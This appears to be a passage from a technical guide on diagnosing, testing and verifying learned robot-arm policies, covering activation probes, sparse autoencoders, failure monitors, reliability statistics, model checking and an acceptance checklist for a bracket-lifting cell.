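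A simpler method, limiting the commanded movement directly, also worked well when the goal was to keep a lift below 10 centimetres or above 20. If a plant can state its requirement as a height, speed or position, it should set that limit outside the network. Steering is more interesting for preferences that are hard to express as coordinates, such as which object to pick up.

### Sparse autoencoders

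A probe can find only a property that somebody has chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a code z, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from the code:

z = TopK(Ah + a), ĥ = Dz + d.

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to make the rebuilt list ĥ as close as possible to h. Each entry of the code is also called a feature. Researchers have to work out what a feature means, if anything, from when it becomes active.

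In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) matched features to events in a robot's movement. They found key moments in the hand's path, grouped similar ones, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. To find out which features mattered, they switched off one feature at a time and reran the task in simulation. The ranges in the table cover four layers.

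| Where the feature was | Normal success | After switching off a top-ranked feature | After switching off a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one late layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, image and language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the ranking clearly picked out features that mattered. Switching off features that were merely very active reduced success by only about 4 points, so high activity is a poor sign that a feature causes the behaviour. In π0.5's action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature ruined the task. That proves that the policy needs the feature, but it is weak evidence of what the feature means. Similarly, cutting the bracket arm's power would stop every lift without showing that the power cable represents lifting.

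In the study, amplifying one feature by half made the simulated robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and all 30 trials succeeded. This feature came from the random sample rather than the ranking, so finding the right one for a desired change still takes some luck.

A sparse autoencoder can also leave out detail that the robot needs. At one layer of OpenVLA, the rebuilt activations preserved 99.9% of the variation in the originals, but using them cut the robot's success rate from 68% to zero. Jin and colleagues' method could miss a dropped bracket, because it identifies events only from the path of the hand and, as they acknowledge, an object can slip without changing that path.

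Other studies have tried different ways to steer a policy. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses features made of several numbers each, and reports changing what a policy perceives, which object it selects and where it locates that object. *RoboIRS* (2026) adds a classifier's weights to the activations, much as Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe's weights.

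### A policy that returns to the old position

Grant and colleagues tested a whole set of activations at once. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the robot was viewing a different scene and had a different instruction. The robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene if the activations represented "pick up the cup", and repeated the old path if they represented "move to this point".

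π0.5 followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The result varied between models, however. By the same measure, the old task prevailed only 57% of the time in GR00T N1.5 and 52% in a small model called SmolVLA.

The researchers repeated the test on a real UR10e arm running π0.5. When they inserted activations, the arm carried out the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did this without the inserted activations. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed its fingers on air or on another block.

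This is strong evidence that these activations control the movement and that they encode positions, not objects. Without the inserted activations, the same policy went to the moved object, so the arm doesn't always ignore where things are. But Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes in objects' positions cut the success rate of OpenVLA and another model to zero, and left π0.5 with at most 38%. A learned policy therefore won't necessarily follow a tray that has moved.

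### How much the instruction matters

Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and found that a probe could identify the type of instruction from each model's late activations more than 99% of the time. The robots often made little use of that information. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

In most of the models, the instruction mattered mainly when the picture left the goal unclear. When the instruction was empty, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 96% of runs in scenes that made the goal more obvious. But π0.5's success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% in those scenes, and from 92.6% to 5.8% in scenes where it could have pursued several goals.

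Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where language affects the action. Using activation patching, they ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with an altered instruction, restored the original activations at one layer, and measured how much the predicted movement changed. Both models reacted little to synonyms or to the name of an absent object, but strongly to an empty instruction and to swapped directions such as "left" for "right".

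For GR00T, swapped directions had some of the largest effects on the movement but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. Engineers therefore can't judge a signal's importance by how much it changes. A faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching isn't always reliable either. Its results correlated closely with the exact ones for GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

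The study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that words influence the action but doesn't show that the models interpret the words correctly. A technician therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "do not pick up bent brackets", and the cell needs a separate check that rejects them.

### Do internal signals foretell failure?

Failure monitors such as SAFE already use a network's internal signals, but an alarm is of little use once the robot can no longer complete the task. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore compared the timing of warnings with a point of no return. To find this point, they restarted a simulated robot from states saved at several moments in a failed run. They defined it as the moment after which the policy recovered in at most a tenth of the restarts.

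Before that point, a predictor based on OpenVLA's sparse features gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The alarm threshold determined how useful the warnings were.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
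| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

In the bracket cell, even the strictest setting would raise about 1,200 false alarms a day and catch only three of the nine drops. The predictor may also succeed partly by recognising the task. OpenVLA completed one of the ten tasks in 80% of runs and another in 12%, so a predictor that only identified the harder task would often be right.

Some individual features were strongly linked to the outcome. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, often with the robot almost motionless beside the object it should have moved. Rogers and colleagues describe this as an association and a possible clue to the cause. They did not test whether the robot would succeed with the feature switched off, so the feature may predict failures without causing them, like the slow clamp in the bracket cell.

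*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method that also predicts the type of failure when it first raises an alarm. In simulation, its top prediction was right 41% of the time on familiar tasks and 27% on new ones. The right type was among its top three predictions 76% of the time on familiar tasks and 66% on new ones. This shortlist could help a technician decide what to check first, but it would not justify replacing a part.

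### What a technician can use now

A technician can run the most useful checks without access to the network, from outside the closed cell, with the robot at reduced speed and the safety controller active.

| Test | Result that reveals a problem |
|---|---|
| Move the tray 5 centimetres, then 10 | The arm reaches for the old position |
| Put a different object where a bracket usually lies | The arm picks it up and carries it to the fixture |
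| Leave the instruction blank | The arm works as before, so the wording has little influence |
| Swap "left" and "right" in an instruction that names a fixture | The arm goes to the same fixture |
| Compare each written claim that the arm is holding a bracket with the force sensor and grip switch | The text and the sensors disagree |

These tests show which inputs control the arm, but not what is happening inside the network. If the arm starts to miss brackets after somebody moves the tray, the technician can use the first test to identify the policy as the likely cause before anyone dismantles the gripper. The technician should record the software version with the results and repeat the tests after an update, because new weights can change the results.

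If the supplier provides access to the activations, an engineer can add the outputs of linear probes to the log. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted some of their probes with only 50 runs. A probe for "bracket held" could show whether the network's activations still indicated a held bracket after the force sensor had registered the slip. The engineer would still need to confirm any cause this suggested, and would have to refit the probe for each new version of the model. Editing the written plan also requires the supplier's help, but a plant can make the results a condition of purchase.

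Steering a working arm through its model's activations and diagnosing faults with sparse autoencoders are both still laboratory techniques. The effects of steering differ between models and even between layers of one model, and nobody has established safe limits for the size of a change. Jin and colleagues kept their changes within a restricted range when they tested steering on a real robot, because stronger changes can cause large, sudden movements that endanger people nearby. To limit what a learned policy can do, a plant should rely on runtime assurance and the safety controller instead.

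## Testing a repair and measuring reliability

With the new fitting in place, the bracket arm's grip force stays at 25 newtons. The technician also wants to correct the weakness in the task program, which starts the fast part of the lift whenever the grip switch is closed. Suppose that a new version also requires a grip of at least 18.5 newtons, and otherwise lowers the bracket back into the tray. Before the arm returns to production, the technician should:

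1. reproduce the fault with the old fitting;
2. apply the fixes, one at a time;
3. repeat the test that produced the fault and show that it is gone;
4. replay old logs through the new program to look for new faults;
5. test the safety functions;
6. record the version of everything that changed.

People often skip the first step because it means putting a bad part back. Suppose the arm dropped the four brackets over four days of round-the-clock work, or about one in every 8,640 lifts. Even with the leaking fitting, it would complete 20 lifts in a row 99.8% of the time, so 20 good lifts after the repair are almost no evidence that the repair worked.

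Measuring the force gives a much stronger test. Suppose that in lifts without a bracket, the force dips by more than 2 newtons in 12 of 20 lifts with the old fitting and in none of 20 with the new one. If the new fitting still leaked as often, the chance of seeing no dips in 20 lifts would be 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. This shows that the leak is gone, but the arm could still drop brackets from other causes.

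### What replay can and cannot show

The technician can run the new force check on last week's log, which covers 60,480 cycles. The check should flag all four drops. If it also flags 30 lifts that succeeded, the new program would put down a good bracket about four times a day, and the technician can adjust the limit before these false alarms reduce production.

Replaying a log can test a new program only up to the point where the program would have acted differently. In the log, the arm speeds up and the bracket falls. The new program would have lowered the bracket instead, and the log can't show whether the bracket would have landed flat or jammed against its neighbour. The technician has to test that action live, for instance by lowering the air pressure on purpose.

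Learned policies have the same problem at every step. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair π0.5, a simulated robot's policy that misunderstood some instructions. On replayed images for "activate the cooktop", a half-strength version of one repair brought the movement closer to the right one than the final version did, but it was not the best candidate in complete runs.

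### The arithmetic of reliability

If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), provided that failures are independent. To raise that to 99%, each step would need to succeed 99.9% of the time. Failures often aren't independent, because one fault, such as a weak air supply, can spoil the grasp, the lift and the carry in the same cycle. If all ten steps always failed in the same cycles, the task would succeed 99% of the time.

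A test without failures also leaves room for doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time.

| Lifts without a drop | Upper bound on the drop rate | Time at ten seconds a lift |
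|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8 minutes |
| 299 | 1.0% | 50 minutes |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 8 hours |
| 25,883 | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,640 | 3 days |

The technician therefore needs three days without a drop to show that the arm now drops fewer brackets than before. A single drop raises the number of lifts needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473. Restarting the count after each drop until a run has none would invalidate the bound.

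The number of clean runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) states that about 45 are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Showing the same with 95% confidence takes 59.

The formula also assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous period of work. If all 299 lifts use the same ten clean brackets on one warm afternoon, they provide little evidence of how the robot will perform with oily brackets or on cold mornings.

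No practical test can show that a safety function meets its required failure rate. A protective stop normally has to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one robot. Designers instead calculate the rate from failure data on the parts and the structure of the circuit. A technician who presses every emergency stop after a repair confirms that the buttons work that day and that nobody has left a wire disconnected.

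Research on self-driving vehicles faces the same gap. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on when road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability. It also describes staged deployment, which limits risk at first and relaxes those limits as the record of safe operation grows.

### What formal verification adds

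A test covers only the sequences of events that occur in it. Model checking, a common form of formal verification, explores the states that a model of the program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. It is good at finding rare sequences, such as a person pressing the grip switch while the arm is waiting for help.

Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025), in *AS2FM*, checked an assembly robot that moves blocks. They modelled its behaviour tree, its ROS 2 programs and its surroundings as 14 linked state machines. Each move had to succeed or, if it was aborted, recovery had to start within a time limit. They found that this held with a probability of only 0.499, because the tree checked for a fallen block before the move but never during it. After they replaced one sequence node with a version that repeats the check at every tick, the probability rose to 1.

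The model made the block fall half the time, so the figure of 0.499 does not describe a real robot. The figure of 1 is also an estimate, because statistical model checking simulates random runs only until the result is probably within 0.01 of the true value. It can therefore miss a fault as rare as one in 8,640.

Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present *BehaVerify*, a tool that checks every state of a finite model. They used it on the switching logic of a published behavior tree for a drone, which should make the drone land when its battery is critical. The tool found a case where the tree resumed an unfinished action and skipped the battery check, so the drone kept flying. The tree's original developers had checked other properties but had no rule about the battery. For the bracket cell, useful rules would include "after a call for help, the arm stays still until someone presses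 reset" and "after the backup controller takes over, the learned policy sends nothing to the motors".

A proof holds only for the modelled program. An ordinary sequence in the PyTrees library repeats its earlier checks at every tick, while BehaviorTree.CPP has a separate "reactive" sequence for this. The same behavior tree can therefore behave differently in the two libraries. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces this risk by turning a tree into a formal model that engineers can both check and run on the robot.

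Proofs about a robot's behaviour usually leave out perception. BehaVerify can include a neural network by calculating its output for every possible input. In one test, a drone's network received four whole numbers with ten possible values each, or 10,000 combinations. With a network that was 99.95% accurate on its training data, the drone never hit an obstacle, but BehaVerify proved that it could stop short of its goal forever. The number of possible colour images of just 640 by 480 pixels has over two million digits, which is too many to check this way. BehaVerify has other methods for larger inputs, but nobody has an exact formula for "this picture shows a bracket" that a checker could use as a rule.

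As *Physical AI* points out, verifying a formula does not guarantee that its terms match the world. A checker can prove that the bracket arm starts carrying only when "bracket held" is true. But if the grip switch is stuck on, "bracket held" is true even when the fingers are empty.

### How many trials a learned policy needs

Finding out whether a new version of a learned policy is better than the old one takes more trials than most people expect. According to *RoboLab* (2026), when a policy succeeds half the time, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials reduce it to about 10. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests on real robots are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials.

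In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) scored 1,340 attempts by a real robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. When he tested the same trained model twice, the number of successes in ten attempts differed by two on average. A new version that succeeds eight times out of ten may therefore be no better than an old one that succeeded six times.

Engineers can learn more from each trial by running the robot with and without the repair from the same starting positions. Zhang and colleagues tested their best repair this way on 765 reworded instructions, and successes rose from 660 to 704. The repair turned 48 failures into successes and four successes into failures. If the repair had no effect, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 8 billion. An earlier test with 200 instructions was too small to show a significant gain.

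A robot's results can change even when its policy stays the same. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) reran an unchanged policy and paired each new run with an earlier one. In 1.8% to 2.3% of pairs, the new run failed where the earlier one had succeeded. With add-ons that corrected the policy's movements, new failures appeared in 4.8% to 10.9% of pairs. A plant should therefore run the old version twice to learn how many new failures to expect by chance.

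It is also risky to stop a comparison as soon as the new version pulls ahead, because an early lead is often luck. Snyder and colleagues' method allows early stopping while controlling this error. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

where r is the result of a trial from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software sets from earlier pairs. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. In tests on existing data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods with a fixed number. It also reached decisions faster when trials earned partial credit, for example for a bracket that the arm lifted but misplaced.

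### Changed conditions and automated tests

For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute's LBM team ran 50 trials on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation, for each combination of task, policy and condition. The team ran the trials blind and in random order. Success fell on most tasks when the researchers changed the conditions, but not always. In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, one policy left the robot in its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs under normal conditions, but never under the changed conditions. A plant therefore needs to test a policy under both normal and changed conditions.

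Automation makes it practical to run many trials. *Physical AI* describes AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and scores each attempt automatically. One station ran about 850 attempts with a drawer in a day and needed human help three times.

The automatic judge is the weak point. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell from images whether a robot had followed its instruction. The model was right 90% of the time in simulation and 74% of the time on real recordings. If a judge with 74% accuracy on both successes and failures scored 1,000 lifts, of which ten failed, it would report about 265 failures. The bracket cell can avoid this problem by using a switch in the fixture to count the brackets that arrive.

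### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. This matters especially for learned policies, which use the same weights in many situations. Training the bracket arm to grip oily brackets could change how it carries clean ones.

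In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, researchers adapted an add-on to new work, and it then succeeded only 25% of the time on the 16 tasks it had learned first. When they filled half of every training batch with those earlier tasks, it succeeded 54% of the time on them and 98% of the time on the new work.

A small edit can keep more of the earlier test evidence valid. Zhang and colleagues' best repair changed only the entries for 65 words or word fragments in a table of 257,152. If an instruction contains none of them, the policy calculates exactly the same movement from the same images as before, so earlier trials with that instruction still count. In the test, none of the 430 runs with such instructions changed outcome. Cowling's more successful way of training π0.5 updated about 430 million weights, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

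Repeating the same training can produce a different policy. The Toyota team notes that its uncertainty estimates apply to one trained model and don't account for differences between training runs. Earlier evidence can still help engineers decide what to expect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how to reuse a vehicle's record in a new operating area if there is reason to believe the vehicle is at least as safe there, but the benefit levels off. The method does not yet cover software updates.

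### An acceptance list for the bracket arm

Published thresholds may not suit a production line. *ROBOGATE* (2026) passes a policy if it meets five limits, including at least 92% successful grasps, no collisions and at most 3% drops. At 8,640 cycles a day, a 3% drop rate would mean about 259 dropped brackets. The limit also applies to the observed rate, so a policy that drops three brackets in 100 would meet it, although its true drop rate could be as high as 7.6%.

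The limits below are invented, and each plant has to choose its own. The last two rows apply only if a learned policy runs the arm.

| Item | Evidence to keep | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The test reproduces the fault | Force graphs from 20 lifts with the old fitting | Clear dips in several lifts |
| The fix removes the fault | Force graphs from 20 lifts with the new fitting | No dip above 2 newtons |
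| The new program handles old cycles correctly | Replay report on last week's log | It flags all four drops and no more than one good lift a day |
| The new branch works | Video and log of ten live lifts at low air pressure | The arm lowers every bracket safely into the tray |
| The task logic follows its rules | Model checker's report, with the rules and the library version | No rule broken |
| Drops are rare | Fixture counts for 299 lifts, with brackets from several batches | No drops; then three days of watched production without one |
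| The safety functions work | Test record for each emergency stop, gate and enabling switch; measured stopping time; checksum of the safety settings | Every device stops the arm, the stopping time fits the safety distance, and the checksum matches the approved one |
| The plant knows what is running | Versions of the program, policy, settings and safety software; part number of the fitting; date and name | The record matches the cell, and a saved copy of the previous version loads correctly |
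| A new policy is no worse than the old one | Paired trials from the same tray positions, some of them never used in training or in choosing the version | No more new failures than when the old version runs twice |
| The policy copes with change | Separate trials with a moved tray, dimmer light and a new batch of brackets | The success rate stays above the plant's limit in each condition |
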